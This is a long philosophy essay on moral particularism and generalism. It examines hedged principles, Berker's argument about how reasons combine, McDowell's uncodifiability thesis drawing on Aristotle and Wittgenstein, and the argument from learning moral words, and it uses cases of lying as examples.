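Two lies make a good test for more carefully hedged principles. In the first, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his victim is hiding, and you send him the wrong way. In the second, a player in a bluffing game claims to hold cards that she doesn't have. The first lie seems permissible because of what is at stake. The second doesn't need that excuse, because deceiving each other is part of the game. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* uses the game to illustrate Dancy's position that a feature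 of a lie that is usually a reason against telling it may become a reason for telling it. On this view, the game enables the change without being part of the reason.

Holton puts the hedge into the principle as a clause, "that's it". His own example is killing in self-defence, but his argument works the same way for lies:

1. This is a lie.
2. If an act is a lie, and that's it, you shouldn't do it.
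3. That's it.
4. So you shouldn't do this.

The clause means that no true principle, together with the facts, supersedes the ones in the argument. One argument supersedes another if it describes the act more specifically and reaches an incompatible verdict. When the murderer is at the door, a second argument starts from the premise that this lie will save someone from a murderer and concludes that you may tell it. Step 3 of the first argument is therefore false. This solves a logical problem for Holton. Adding a premise never makes a valid argument invalid, so if new facts could overturn the argument against lying, it was seemingly never valid. With the clause, the argument stays valid and the new facts show only that one of its premises is false. In the case of the bluff, a principle about lies that are moves in a game supersedes the argument in the same way.

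The "that's it" clause threatens to make even absurd principles impossible to refute. Take the principle that if an act is a lie, and that's it, you should do it. To refute this, we need a lie that you shouldn't tell and to which the clause applies. But for any lie you shouldn't tell, we can construct a superseding argument by adding an irrelevant truth: if an act is a lie, and grass is green, and that's it, you shouldn't do it. The clause in the original principle is then false for every such lie, so the principle is never refuted. Holton, who credits this worry to Timothy Williamson, replies that a genuine moral principle contains no unnecessary clauses. He admits that the details are not obvious, though everyone in this debate needs some way to keep irrelevant facts out of explanations.

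The clause partly satisfies both sides. Generalists get the justifications they were promised under Holton's principled particularism, while particularists can point out that each one rests on a premise, "that's it", that nobody can be certain of. Holton thinks the law already works like this. A court states a rule and decides a case by it, and a later court can decide differently by pointing to a further fact, which makes the clause false in the new case without making the earlier ruling wrong. He also observes that utilitarians need a similar premise, because they can't judge an act by the pleasures and pains it would cause unless their list is complete. But the clause doesn't make the hardest part of judging any easier, because you still have to be good at noticing what matters to know that nothing else matters about this lie.

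Mark Lance and Margaret Little instead take "lying is wrong" to mean that lying is wrong in privileged conditions, roughly the normal ones. We understand exceptions, such as the murderer at the door and the bluffing game, as departures from these conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their account covers more than Holton's because a generalisation can fail to apply when it has lost its point in the circumstances, even if no other principle supersedes it. This seems right about the bluff, since nobody at the table thinks that lying is bad but excused by the importance of the game.

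Lance and Little call themselves particularists and deny that there are exceptionless principles. But they also use generalisations to explain why acts are right or wrong, which was much of what generalists wanted. How much they have conceded depends on whether anyone could list what makes conditions "privileged". If so, we could add the list to the principle and would have an ordinary principle without exceptions. Otherwise, recognising those conditions is a skill of the kind that particularists have always emphasised.

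Väyrynen thinks that we also need to explain the normal cases, such as why lying counts against an act at all rather than being morally neutral. His own example is inequality. Perhaps unequal shares of well-being are bad because, and only when, they are unfair or fail to benefit everyone. If so, the absence of these features explains why other inequalities are harmless. A hedged principle, as he understands it, includes this common basis for the rule and its exceptions. We could similarly suppose that lying is wrong because it abuses a trust that the listener is entitled to have in the speaker. The other card players have no such trust, and the murderer isn't entitled to it.

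This is the most generalist of the hedged accounts, because the principle explains its own exceptions, so nobody has to list them in advance. It also weakens Dancy's charge of accident, since the same explanation accounts for both the rule and its exceptions. The particularist can ask whether abusing someone's trust always counts against an act. If it does, the atomist seems to have found a constant reason underlying the varying one. If it doesn't, we need a further basis to explain when it does. Väyrynen can accept either answer, since he is defending principles and not atomism, but he still has to show how hedged principles explain anything. He concedes that the explanations they support are not deductions and are still "in search of a model".

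John Horty treats reasons as defaults, rules that support a conclusion unless something blocks it. Reasoning with defaults is non-monotonic, which means new information can make us withdraw a conclusion without giving up any of our original premises. If a statement would be a lie, we conclude by default that you shouldn't make it. When the murderer arrives, a second default, that you should save a life when you can, conflicts with the first and takes priority. In the game, the first default is switched off, so no conflict arises. Horty can therefore distinguish outweighed reasons from disabled ones, which Holton's clause alone doesn't let us do.

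As Väyrynen points out, a logic in which further facts can overturn any conclusion gives particularists no advantage over generalists who accept exceptions. The logic's defaults are general, and Horty argues that general principles of reasoning explain how enablers and disablers work. If a finite set of defaults and priorities were enough, generalism would be correct. Particularists therefore have to maintain that new cases will always require new defaults, or new priorities among the old ones, which the logic neither establishes nor rules out.

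In the most recent of these proposals, Ravi Thakral argues that moral principles are generics, sentences such as "tigers have stripes", which is true even though some tigers lack them. "Lying is wrong" can likewise be true despite exceptions such as the murderer and the card game. Generics differ in how many exceptions they allow. "Mosquitoes have wings" allows few, while "mosquitoes carry West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes don't carry it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that on this model "pleasure is good" may have far fewer exceptions than "stealing is wrong", and that a principle against torturing babies for fun may have none, like the rule that bishops move diagonally in chess.

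On Thakral's account, the principles that parents teach their children are true, and he explains why some seem much firmer than others. That should satisfy a generalist who wanted only this much. But the particularist is still right that these principles don't settle what to think about a given case, because they are generics. You can know that mosquitoes carry the virus without knowing whether the one on your arm does, and you can know that lying is wrong without knowing whether to lie to the man at the door.

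### What does "counts in favour" mean without a formula?

The generalists discussed so far defend principles. Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, instead attacks the particularists' idea of a reason. He argues that particularists picture morality as having three levels. Non-moral facts, such as that a statement would be a lie, give rise to reasons, each with a polarity and a weight, and the reasons together determine which acts are right. Particularists believe that both steps vary with context in ways that no finite principle captures. Berker thinks that they cannot believe this about both steps and still know what they mean by "reason".

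His argument relies on what he calls the combinatorial function, which takes the polarity and weight of every reason in a case and returns which of the available acts are right and which are wrong. If reasons determine what is right, such a function must exist, whether or not anyone can write it down. The simplest version adds up the values of the reasons for and against each act. Suppose you can lie to the murderer or refuse to answer him. The fact that the statement is a lie counts against making it (−3), and the fact that it would protect the victim counts in favour (+8), so the total for lying is 5. If refusing to answer has a total of 0, and the right act is the one with the highest total, you should lie.

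Here "counts against" has a clear meaning, because the −3 lowers the total. If we cube the first number before adding, we get −27 + 8 = −19, and refusing becomes the right act. This is a different morality, but the fact that the statement is a lie still counts against making it. If we square the first number instead, we get 9 + 8 = 17, so the reason against lying strengthens the case for lying. If we multiply the two numbers, we get −24, but two reasons against an act, −3 and −8, would give +24 and so a strong case for doing it. If we square or multiply, it is hard to see why anyone would call the first number a reason against anything.

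Berker calls a function quasi-additive if every reason makes a discernible contribution to the result, and always in the direction of its polarity. Adding and cubing pass this test, while squaring and multiplying fail it, as do the vast majority of possible functions. His argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. To call a fact a reason for an act is to say that it contributes towards the act's being right.
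2. This makes sense only if the combinatorial function is quasi-additive.
3. Particularists hold that no finite formula expresses the combinatorial function.
4. They therefore have no grounds for claiming that it is quasi-additive.
5. So they have no coherent notion of a reason for action.

A particularist might define reasons differently, but Berker thinks that holism blocks the obvious alternatives. One is that a reason is whatever passes the isolation test, which would make every reason constant. Another is that a reason for an act is something whose removal would make the act less right. Dancy's counterexample is that I may have a reason to do something because it is for a friend, even though it might be even better to do the same thing for someone who isn't a friend. Taking away the friendship would then make the act more right, although the friendship was a reason for it. A particularist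 might instead say that reasons favour acts, without mentioning rightness. Berker replies that a function would still have to take us from the reasons to the act they support, and that his argument would apply to that function too.

He compares the result to a version of Newton's physics in which the force one particle exerts on another depends on where all the other particles are, and no formula determines how the separate forces combine. We could still observe how each particle moves, but it would be unclear what we meant by saying that one particle pulls on another.

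The weak point is step 4. Particularists could say that reasons, by definition, contribute in the direction of their polarity. Berker doubts that such a technical condition could be true by definition, and asks why, if it is, the whole formula couldn't be true by definition too. Particularists could also suggest that one quasi-additive formula applies in some cases and another in others, with no finite rule for which applies when. Berker answers with a counterexample. Suppose the total is the sum of two reasons' values, except that we subtract 500 when the first reason has a value of exactly 10. Each formula is quasi-additive by itself, but the combination is not, because in the exceptional case the subtraction turns a contribution of +10 into one of −490.

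Lechler (2012), in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that this happens only with some combinations. Suppose that in some cases we simply add up the reasons, and in others we double the weight of the reasons against before adding. A reason against an act then always lowers the total, whichever formula applies. If no finite rule determines which formula applies in which case, the whole function is quasi-additive and yet nobody can write it down, a combination Berker thought particularists could not have. Lechler adds that particularists need not know that the whole function is quasi-additive to talk sensibly about reasons. It may be enough that it has behaved that way in every case they have considered.

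Dancy makes this defence harder, because he seems to deny quasi-additivity outright. He writes that reasons are like rats, since two that are supposedly on the same side may turn and fight each other. Lechler answers with an example about choosing a bar. The musicians at one bar are bad, which is a reason not to go. Then you learn that they play folk music, which you don't much like, so you have another reason not to go. But you find bad playing easier to bear in folk music, so you end up less reluctant than before. If the bad playing counted as −6 at first, and the folk music counts as −1 by itself but also reduces the weight of the bad playing to −2, the total rises from −6 to −3. Both reasons still count against going, and the total rises only because the folk music also acts as an attenuator of the other reason.

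Lechler's doubling example is enough to defeat the charge of incoherence. We often know something general about how a thing works without having a formula for it. A cook knows that more salt makes a soup saltier, but has no formula for calculating from the ingredients how good the soup will be. Lechler's appeal to past cases is less convincing, because someone who doubts that particularists know what a reason is will also doubt that they have correctly counted the reasons in those cases. Berker is still partly right, because a particularist who accepts Lechler's defence can no longer say, as Dancy has, that there is "variability all the way down". Each reason must at least count in its own direction whenever it combines with others. This is a constraint on all reasons, but it is hardly a moral principle of the kind that particularists reject, since nobody could use it to work out whether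 lying, or anything else, is wrong.

Berker considers two ways for particularists to retreat. They could accept a finite formula for combining reasons and keep only holism. But then they would have to join debates they regard as misguided, such as whether the right act is the one with the most reason in its favour or merely one with enough. Or they could stop treating individual reasons as the basis of morality, and say that the whole situation makes an act right or wrong in a way that nobody can codify. Berker thinks this second option would be truer to the spirit of particularism. But particularists would lose their main argument, since holism is a claim about individual reasons, and he suspects that nobody could ever establish the view that remained. Particularists who choose this option need a case for uncodifiability that doesn't begin with reasons. The best-known attempt is McDowell's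 argument about what it is to follow a rule.

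## Why would practical wisdom resist being written down as rules?

Aristotle doubts that ethics can have exact rules, first because of its subject matter. Wealth and courage are good, but both sometimes harm the people who have them, so general statements about their value hold only for the most part. Giving advice is harder still. Aristotle writes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that the aim of studying ethics is "not knowledge but action", and people act in particular situations. He says that no craft covers these situations, and that people must work out for themselves what each one calls for, as doctors and navigators do. A good-tempered person, for example, gets angry neither too easily nor too rarely, but no general account marks exactly where too much anger begins. Aristotle leaves that judgment to perception, a word he also uses for seeing that something is a loaf of bread and that it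 is fully baked.

Particularists such as Martha Nussbaum, McDowell and Dancy find their own view in these passages. On their reading, a virtuous person's perceptions of particular cases are fundamental, and general rules only summarise them. Irwin (2000) rejects this reading in *Ethics as an inexact science*. He thinks the dispute is about whether rules or perceptions have priority, since particularists can admit that some principles are true and useful, and their opponents can admit that nobody acts well without trained perception. For example, both sides can accept that people should usually repay their debts. They disagree about whether this is true because it sums up what virtuous people have seen in many cases, or whether virtuous people are right about those cases because they conform to it. Irwin finds no good evidence that Aristotle thought of such rules as mere summaries.

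Irwin thinks that Aristotle relies on perception in ethics for a practical reason. Fully qualified rules would be hard to learn and apply, and anyone skilled enough to apply them could manage without them. Similarly, a baker could replace her trained eye with a thermometer, a table of temperatures for each kind of bread and a chart of the right colours, but learning what a finished loaf looks like is easier. This doesn't show that nobody could write the rules. Aristotle also uses some general rules to explain exceptions to others. For example, we should normally repay a debt before giving a present to a friend, but what we owe our parents can take priority over repaying a debt. A general rule about parents explains this exception, so the exception doesn't rest only on the details of one case.

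Some of Aristotle's generalisations seem to have no exceptions. Irwin lists several, including that it is always better to be brave than cowardly, that one should never face great danger for a trivial reason, and that one should never make fun of people just to raise a laugh, without regard for what is fine or useful.

Leibowitz, in *Particularism in Aristotle's Nicomachean Ethics*, defends a particularist reading, but he defines particularism differently from Irwin, as the view that we can explain why acts are right without exceptionless principles. He therefore accepts that his reading is consistent with Irwin's conclusion. He argues that Aristotle was addressing well-brought-up people who could already tell which acts were right, much as native speakers can tell which sentences are grammatical without knowing why, and that Aristotle wanted to teach them to explain what they already knew.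 Vaccarezza (2023) offers a "moderate" reading, on which Aristotle gives priority to particulars but is not a particularist. Irwin seems right that the remarks about perception leave open whether anyone could write a complete set of rules, so a further argument is needed to show that nobody could.

### Kindness as knowledge

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) starts from the virtuous person, whereas many philosophers look for principles of right conduct first and then define virtue as a tendency to follow them. His main example is kindness. We can rely on a kind person to act kindly when the situation requires it. Her reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware of what it requires, unlike a lioness defending her cubs by blind instinct. She doesn't need the word "kind", and may think of what she does only as the thing to do. But she is reliably sensitive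 to a certain sort of requirement, and McDowell thinks we can call such a sensitivity knowledge.

He then argues that nobody can fully have one virtue without having the others. Suppose a teacher is marking the exam of a pupil who will be very upset if he fails. If kindness were just a tendency to spare people's feelings, it would lead her to pass him, which would be unfair to the rest of the class. But McDowell assumes that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so a kind teacher must also be able to see when fairness matters more than feelings. Since any virtue can bear on the same situation as any other, she needs all of them. On this view, kindness and fairness are aspects of a single ability to recognise what situations require. Schuringa (2022), in *Second Nature, Phronēsis, and Ethical Outlooks*, finds the same idea in Aristotle and describes practical wisdom as the unity of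 the ethical virtues.

If virtue is knowledge, anyone who sees a situation exactly as a virtuous person does should act as she does. But it seems a man can see that he ought to stand by his friends in a battle and still run away. McDowell follows Aristotle in replying that the man's desire to escape has clouded his view of the situation. Aristotle distinguished virtue from continence, which is doing the right thing by overcoming a desire to do something else. McDowell thinks this distinction makes little sense if a brave person weighs the danger against the reasons for staying, because giving the danger some weight would seem to involve feeling some inclination to run. On his view, her reason for staying silences the danger, so that in this situation she doesn't see it as any reason to leave. She still cares about her survival, and whether courage requires her to face the danger at all depends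 partly on how large the risk is compared with what she could achieve by facing it.

Silencing is hard to accept as an account of every virtuous act. When Clara missed lunch with her friend to drive an injured stranger to hospital, her promise still counted, which is why she owed her friend an apology. But the argument against rules doesn't depend on silencing, because someone who weighs her reasons may also have no rule for weighing them.

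### The missing premise

If virtue is knowledge, it is natural to ask what the virtuous person knows, and to expect the answer to be a set of general statements. We could then explain her decisions with what philosophers call a practical syllogism:

1. One should comfort a friend who is in trouble.
2. This friend is in trouble.
3. So I should comfort him.

The major premise states something general about how to live, and the minor premise adds a fact about the situation. To explain everything a virtuous person does in this way, we would need major premises that covered every case. McDowell thinks it quite implausible that anyone could codify a "reasonably adult moral outlook". However subtle and thoughtful the people who wrote a code were, they would eventually meet cases in which applying it mechanically struck them as wrong. They needn't have changed their minds, because the code never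 captured what they thought.

Suppose the friend is in trouble for bullying a colleague, and wants comfort so that he can go on feeling justified. We could add an exception for friends who deserve their trouble, but then we would want a further exception for a bully who is close to despair. This makes McDowell's claim plausible, but he doesn't prove that every code must fail like this. He refers to Aristotle's discussion of equity, which concerns cases where following the letter of a law would be a mistake. Irwin points out that Aristotle appeals in such cases to the law's aim, which is itself general. A generalist can therefore say that the code needed a better statement of its aim, much like the common basis in Väyrynen's hedged principles. McDowell answers in a footnote that if general considerations do recommend a universal formula, its terms will themselves give rise to hard cases. People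 who agree that the point of comforting friends is to do them good may still disagree about whether comforting this friend would do him good.

### Adding two

McDowell spends more of the paper explaining why people resist his conclusion than arguing for it. He blames a prejudice about rationality. Acting rationally requires consistency, and people assume that nobody can go on doing the same thing in new cases without a universal principle to guide them. He attacks this assumption with an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, in which someone extends the series 2, 4, 6, 8 by adding 2. The person gets everything right up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and cannot see the mistake.

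We are inclined to think that a person who understands "add 2" has something like clockwork in his mind that produces the right numbers. McDowell thinks that this supposed mechanism adds nothing to our confidence that he will write 1002 after 1000, because our only evidence for it is the evidence we already had for expecting 1002. He doesn't want to undermine that confidence. But whatever the person has said or written so far covers only a finite part of an endless series. All of it is compatible with his writing 1004 instead, which would show that the mechanism had not been guiding him. Looking into your own mind doesn't help, since he too could have said in advance that he knew he would never go wrong.

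A scientist might still predict what the person will write from the state of his brain. McDowell accepts this, but replies that we expect more than the right marks on paper. The person could write 1002 and 1004 while feeling that sheer habit had taken over, and no longer see this as going on in the same way. We are as confident that he won't have this experience as we are that he will write the right numbers.

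On this view, our confidence rests on what the philosopher Stanley Cavell, borrowing from Wittgenstein, calls forms of life. We learn words in a few contexts and then use them in new ones. We mostly agree about how to do so because we share interests, feelings, a sense of humour and a sense of what is similar to what, and nothing else guarantees that agreement. Cavell calls this vision terrifying, and McDowell describes the feeling as a kind of vertigo. To escape it, people imagine a rule as a set of rails running ahead of us, which no one who understands the rule can leave. McDowell calls this a consoling myth, and his cure is to stop trying to look at our practices from outside.

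McDowell argues that even mathematical proofs depend on a shared sense of what is similar to what, although we notice it less because mathematics has no hard cases. If he is right, moral judgments that don't follow from a formula look less suspicious by comparison. Imagine that two sisters disagree about whether it was cruel to tell their dying father that his son was in prison, though they agree on all the other facts. When the arguments run out, one of them says, "But don't you see?" McDowell thinks she may be applying the word "cruel" correctly even though she has only her appreciation of this case to rely on. There can be something for her sister to see even if no definition of cruelty would prove the point, so the sisters need not simply decide what to say.

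She can still argue with her sister. She can describe what happened differently, or talk about why cruelty matters. Such arguments fall short of proof, but McDowell counts them as appeals to reason. He also denies that a virtuous person always sees the answer at a glance. Selfish fantasy distorts people's vision, so he recommends humility about whether one has seen a case correctly.

### The friend and the party

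Without a code, McDowell needs another way to explain how a virtuous person's general outlook leads to her decisions. Suppose a woman misses a pleasant party to talk to a friend. She cares about her friends' welfare, and she knows that this one is in trouble and open to comfort, so her motive is intelligible. But she could have gone with the same motive even if she had thought that going was not the thing to do. We still need to know why she acted on this concern rather than another.

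In *Virtue, Reason, and Principle*, Wallace (1991) describes a driver who stops on her way home from work to help a stranger push his car out of a snowbank. If she were instead taking a badly injured friend to hospital, stopping would be wrong, even if she did it out of exactly the same benevolence.

A general ranking of concerns would explain the difference, but McDowell thinks that nobody can draw one up in advance for every predicament. Instead, the virtuous person sees one fact as salient, meaning that it stands out as the fact to act on. For the woman in his example, this is her friend's trouble and not the party. Her conception of how to live leads her to pick out this fact from all those that might have given her a reason, and the fact then engages her concern for her friends and moves her to act. The real major premise is therefore her whole conception of how to live, which nobody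 can definitively write down. Someone teaching it could offer only rough generalisations and examples followed by "and so on", and rely on the listener to catch on.

Some philosophers would divide what this woman sees into a plain fact about her friend and a desire that makes the fact matter to her. McDowell answers that the desire can't just be concern for her friends, because that doesn't explain why this concern was the one that moved her. Her conception of how to live would explain it, but he thinks nobody can understand this conception apart from the way she sees particular situations. He assumes here that the conception is uncodifiable. If someone could state it as a general principle, the division might work after all, so this part of the paper can't also be evidence that no such principle exists.

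### Four meanings of "uncodifiable"

To say that nobody can codify practical wisdom could mean any of the following:

- No finite set of rules covers every case.
- No set of rules gives the right verdicts to people who apply it mechanically, without using moral judgment.
- No set of rules gives the right verdicts if it contains only non-moral terms.
- Wise people cannot state the rules they follow.

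Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Native speakers of English follow many grammatical rules that they cannot state, but a linguist can write them down. "Do what is just" is short and perhaps always correct, but nobody could apply it mechanically. A list that described every possible case in non-moral terms and gave the right verdict for each could be used without moral judgment, but it would be endless.

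McDowell's remarks about codes mainly support the claim about mechanical application, since he expects every code to go wrong when applied mechanically. He also concludes that no universal formula captures a moral outlook, which would rule out finite codes of any kind, but his support for this is weaker. He shows only that we don't have to assume such a formula exists. A formula containing the word "cruel" could be finite and true and still leave the two sisters disagreeing. McDowell doesn't argue in the 1979 paper that such words resist translation into non-moral terms. He took this up in 1981 with the idea of shapelessness, that the acts a moral term applies to have nothing in common that we could state in non-moral terms. Many wise people are inarticulate, but McDowell also denies that there must be a hidden formula behind their judgments for a cleverer person to discover.

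### Does arithmetic prove too much?

If Wittgenstein's considerations apply even to "add 2", they cannot show that ethics is harder to codify than arithmetic. "Add 2" is a good rule because it can be stated briefly and children can apply it without being wise. A rule can therefore depend on shared forms of life and still be a good code.

McDowell can accept this, because he uses the example only to answer an objection. People doubt that judgments without a formula can be consistent or rational, and he replies that even judgments with a formula depend on a shared sense of similarity. The evidence that ethics has no formula must come from elsewhere, such as the difficulty of writing a code that satisfies its own author and the hard cases that remain unresolved after all the arguments have been given. His reply is fair, but it means the most striking part of the paper doesn't positively support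 uncodifiability. Irwin jokingly suggests that McDowell's Wittgensteinian arguments are hard to find in Aristotle.

Wallace adds that philosophers who defend principles need not be trying to escape from vertigo. T. M. Scanlon, for example, thinks moral reasoning appeals to a desire to act in ways we can justify to others, on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. As Wallace reads him, Scanlon is trying to make sense of our moral practices, not to give them a foundation from outside. A critic would therefore have to find a fault in Scanlon's interpretation of those practices and offer a better one, not just raise general doubts about foundations.

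### "Do what is honest"

Rosalind Hursthouse, a leading defender of virtue ethics, holds that it has rules of its own. Each virtue gives us an instruction, such as "do what is honest", and each vice gives us a prohibition, such as "do not do what is dishonest". There are only as many rules as there are virtues and vices. If they are correct, it seems we can codify virtue after all.

How good a code this is depends on what the virtue words mean. If they have their ordinary sense, the rules have exceptions. Passing the pupil who deserved to fail would be kind to him, and wiping the torturer's brow would be considerate, though both acts would be wrong. In McDowell's stricter sense, kindness never leads to a wrong act, because it includes the ability to see when fairness matters more. "Do what is kind" then has no exceptions, but only someone with all the virtues can reliably tell what it requires.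 Irwin makes a related point that the advice to do the finest action open to you may be correct in all circumstances but doesn't help much in deciding what to do. He compares it to knowing that every month has fewer than thirty-five days when you need to know which day is the last of this month so that you can pay your bills then.

Hursthouse could reply that her rules are more useful than this. If a shopkeeper gives you too much change, you don't need much wisdom to see that keeping it would be dishonest. Virtue rules probably codify a good deal of ordinary decency. They help least when people disagree about what counts as honest or kind, or when honesty and kindness seem to conflict, and people most want advice from someone wise in these cases.

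A simpler rule would be that an act is right if and only if a fully virtuous person might do it in the circumstances. Leibowitz, who cites Hursthouse among its defenders, thinks this rule explains nothing, even if it is true. A virtuous person presumably does something because it is right, so an explanation of why it is right should mention the features that led her to choose it. *Virtue Ethics and Particularism* also resists Hursthouse's attempt to tie right action to what virtuous people would do. It defends the view that virtue ethics can guide us by showing what a better version of ourselves might look like, but not by telling us how to act.

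### Simpler kinds of virtue

McDowell's conclusion may also depend on how much he includes in virtue. He assumes that a virtuous person reliably reaches the right verdict, but virtue could be something simpler. Perhaps an honest person is someone who never lies, or perhaps her honesty amounts to a contributory principle against lying, like those of Ross. We could write down either kind of honesty as a rule.

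The best reply is that a principle counting lies against an act would codify honesty but not wisdom. Someone who counts both lies and hurt feelings against an act still has to decide what to do when she can spare a person's feelings only by lying. If she regularly gets this wrong, she isn't wise, however firmly she holds both principles. Critics can use "virtue" for something simpler than McDowell had in mind, but then they would not be talking about practical wisdom.

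Even someone who accepted an absolute ban on lying would need practical wisdom to decide what to do. Brown (2024), in *The Use of Reason*, quotes Hursthouse's account of a story that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe told in a lecture. An old woman in Austria under Nazi rule was sheltering Jews in her attic when a young SS officer came to the door and asked about them. Anscombe said that the woman must not lie, and then, after a long silence, that of course she must not tell the truth either. According to Anscombe, the woman did neither. She pretended to take the officer for her sister's son, kissed him, exclaimed at how tall he had grown and made him stay for coffee and cakes, and he was too embarrassed to correct her or press his question.

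Many people would say that she should simply have lied, but suppose that Anscombe was right about both prohibitions. Someone could know both and never think of greeting the officer as a nephew, or think of it only after he had searched the attic. Brown concludes that reasoning well requires not only conforming to rules, however abstract, but also noticing and remembering whatever helps to solve the problem.

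### Is it enough to apply principles with judgment?

Generalists can accept all this and keep their principles. Wallace calls McDowell's attack on mechanical rules something of a caricature, and cites Onora O'Neill among the interpreters of Kant who have emphasised how complicated it is to apply the categorical imperative. A person has to work out what her maxim is before she can test it, and that isn't a mechanical task. If the test shows that she ought to be helpful, she still needs judgment and imagination to see what would be truly helpful in her situation and culture. Wallace also thinks that such principles are only meant to limit what we may do in pursuing our ends. Principles might therefore be able to state these moral limits, even though a complete conception of the good life may well be too detailed for any principle to capture.

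This objection is stronger than the others because its proponents can accept that rules fail when people apply them mechanically, while denying that this is a problem for principles. A defender of McDowell should reply that wise people need judgment for more than applying principles. Wallace's driver may accept that she should help strangers and look after her friends, and she may know exactly what each principle requires of her, but she still has to see that the journey to the hospital comes first.

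A generalist can add that serious injuries matter more than stranded cars, which seems safe. But the driver may next meet a stranger whose injuries are worse than her friend's. The two sides then disagree again about whether such additions would ever end, and McDowell's argument doesn't settle this.

Wallace also suggests that judgment without principles might resemble a wine connoisseur's. The connoisseur can say what makes a particular wine good, although no set of principles explains what makes every good wine good. Similarly, the driver should be able to mention her friend's injuries if someone asks why she didn't stop for the stranger. If she had nothing to say, we would doubt that she knew what she was doing. Being able to give such reasons makes practical wisdom less mysterious than a bare power of intuition would be.

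However, we trust connoisseurs partly because they tend to agree. If they rarely agreed about which wines were good, we would doubt that their judgments had much rational support. Wallace thinks moral disagreement today is extensive enough to raise the same doubt about virtue. McDowell could reply that each moral community has its own connoisseurs, but then it is unclear why outsiders should care about their judgments, any more than people with no taste for twelve-tone music have to care about it. Wallace doesn't regard this as a refutation and concludes only that it is too early to give up on principles.

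Practical wisdom, like a connoisseur's skill, has to be learned. McDowell thinks that a few examples, with some explanation of why each action was right, can teach a person to judge new cases without guessing at a formula behind the examples. His critics doubt that anyone could learn this way unless the examples shared a pattern.

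## How could anyone learn to judge new cases without a pattern to learn?

Nadia is six and has learned the word "unfair" from a few dozen examples. Her parents and teachers have used it for a boy who pushed into a queue, two very unequal slices of cake her brother cut, and a teacher who kept the whole class in because two pupils were talking. When she hears that a football coach has picked his own son ahead of better players, she calls that unfair too, although nobody has ever talked to her about picking teams. If unfair acts had nothing in common except being unfair, it would be hard to explain how she got this right.

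Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith turned this kind of ability into an argument against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out their argument and defends particularists against it. Somewhat simplified, it runs:

1. We learn the word "right" from a finite number of examples.
2. We can then apply it correctly to acts of kinds we have never come across.
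3. The best explanation of this ability is that right acts share a pattern, which we have picked up.
4. The pattern must be non-moral, because moral words apply to acts in virtue of what the acts are otherwise like.
5. Someone could in principle state any pattern that finite minds can pick up, however complicated it is.
6. So there is a true general statement that links a non-moral pattern to rightness.

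The argument doesn't require reasons to be constant. Jackson, Pettit and Smith give the example of someone who learns that an act breaks a promise and judges it wrong. She then learns that breaking it was necessary to save a life, and decides the act was right. Later she learns that many more people died as a result, and returns to her first judgment. Each new descriptive fact changes her verdict, so the pattern she has learned must cover how such facts combine.

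The pattern doesn't have to be a single feature, either. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common and are united only by overlapping similarities, which he called family resemblances. Tennis and chess both have a winner, chess and patience are both played on a table, and patience and bouncing a ball against a wall both suit one player. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that such games still share an either-or feature, since each has a winner, or takes place on a table, or suits one player. Tsu grants that this is more interesting than a bare list of games, which we couldn't use to classify a game that wasn't on it. But an election has a winner too, so the list of features would need a lot more work to pick out only games.

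### The outsider

McDowell had already given particularists a reason to doubt that moral words follow a non-moral pattern. In *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981), he imagined an outsider trying to master a community's word for some virtue without sharing its members' outlook, or even trying to make sense of what they admire. The outsider could list every act to which the community had applied the word and describe each in non-moral terms. McDowell thinks that however long the list, there might be nothing in those terms that grouped just these acts together. If so, the outsider could not predict how the community would use the word next.

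Tsu illustrates this with filial piety. When an elderly man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents, a Chinese observer may see him as showing filial piety. A foreigner could watch several of these dances and describe exactly what they had in common, yet have no idea why anyone would call them pious. He would be even less able to say what else counts as filial piety.

Shapelessness is the thesis that moral terms work like this. Tsu points out that particularists who reject every principle linking non-moral features to moral verdicts have to accept it. If all right acts, and only those, shared some non-moral feature, we could write a principle saying that acts with this feature are right.

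Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* separates a weak version of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak version, no non-moral pattern is part of the meaning of a moral word, so people can understand the word without knowing of any such pattern. On the strong version, no such pattern exists, so even someone who knew exactly which acts were right could never find one. The word "water" shows how the weak version could be true and the strong one false. People used the word competently for centuries before chemists found out what water is made of, so its composition was not part of the word's meaning.

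The argument from learning, if it succeeds, refutes only the strong version. Nadia may be responding to a pattern in unfair acts, much as people once picked out water by its look and taste, even though the pattern is not part of what "unfair" means. Jackson, Pettit and Smith claim much more than that learners pick up a pattern. Schroeder (2007), in *a matter of principle*, describes their position as "constitutive generalism", the view that the basic moral principles are conceptual truths, which people must accept to be competent in moral thought. McKeever and Ridge reject this view, although they are generalists too. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they argue that analysing moral concepts cannot settle the dispute over particularism.

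But particularists need the strong version, because a generalist can accept the weak one. A utilitarian could say that maximising happiness is what makes acts right, but that nobody could discover this just by reflecting on the word "right". Väyrynen finds no direct argument for the strong version in the literature. McDowell claims only to remove a prejudice against it, by showing that supervenience doesn't rule it out. The strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone explicitly defend is Kirchin's, that moral terms are shapeless for all we know, and Väyrynen replies that they may equally well not be shapeless.

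This puts the burden of proof on Jackson, Pettit and Smith, since they say there must be a pattern, whereas McDowell says only that there need not be one. A particularist could resist them by explaining how people learn without appealing to a pattern, and wouldn't have to show that right acts have none.

### Other ways to learn a word

Tsu first replies that several such explanations are available. One comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who held that most concepts have no interesting feature common to every instance, and that people instead learn the features of typical instances. In her experiments, people identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins as birds. We should expect this if they compare each animal with a typical bird, but a theory on which they detect a feature common to both doesn't explain the delay. Perhaps Nadia likewise compares the coach with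 the boy who pushed into the queue and finds them similar enough.

Tsu takes a second explanation from Horty's work on defaults. Part of understanding the word "bird" is knowing that birds fly by default, even though flying isn't something all birds have in common. Another part is knowing that penguins and ostriches are exceptions.

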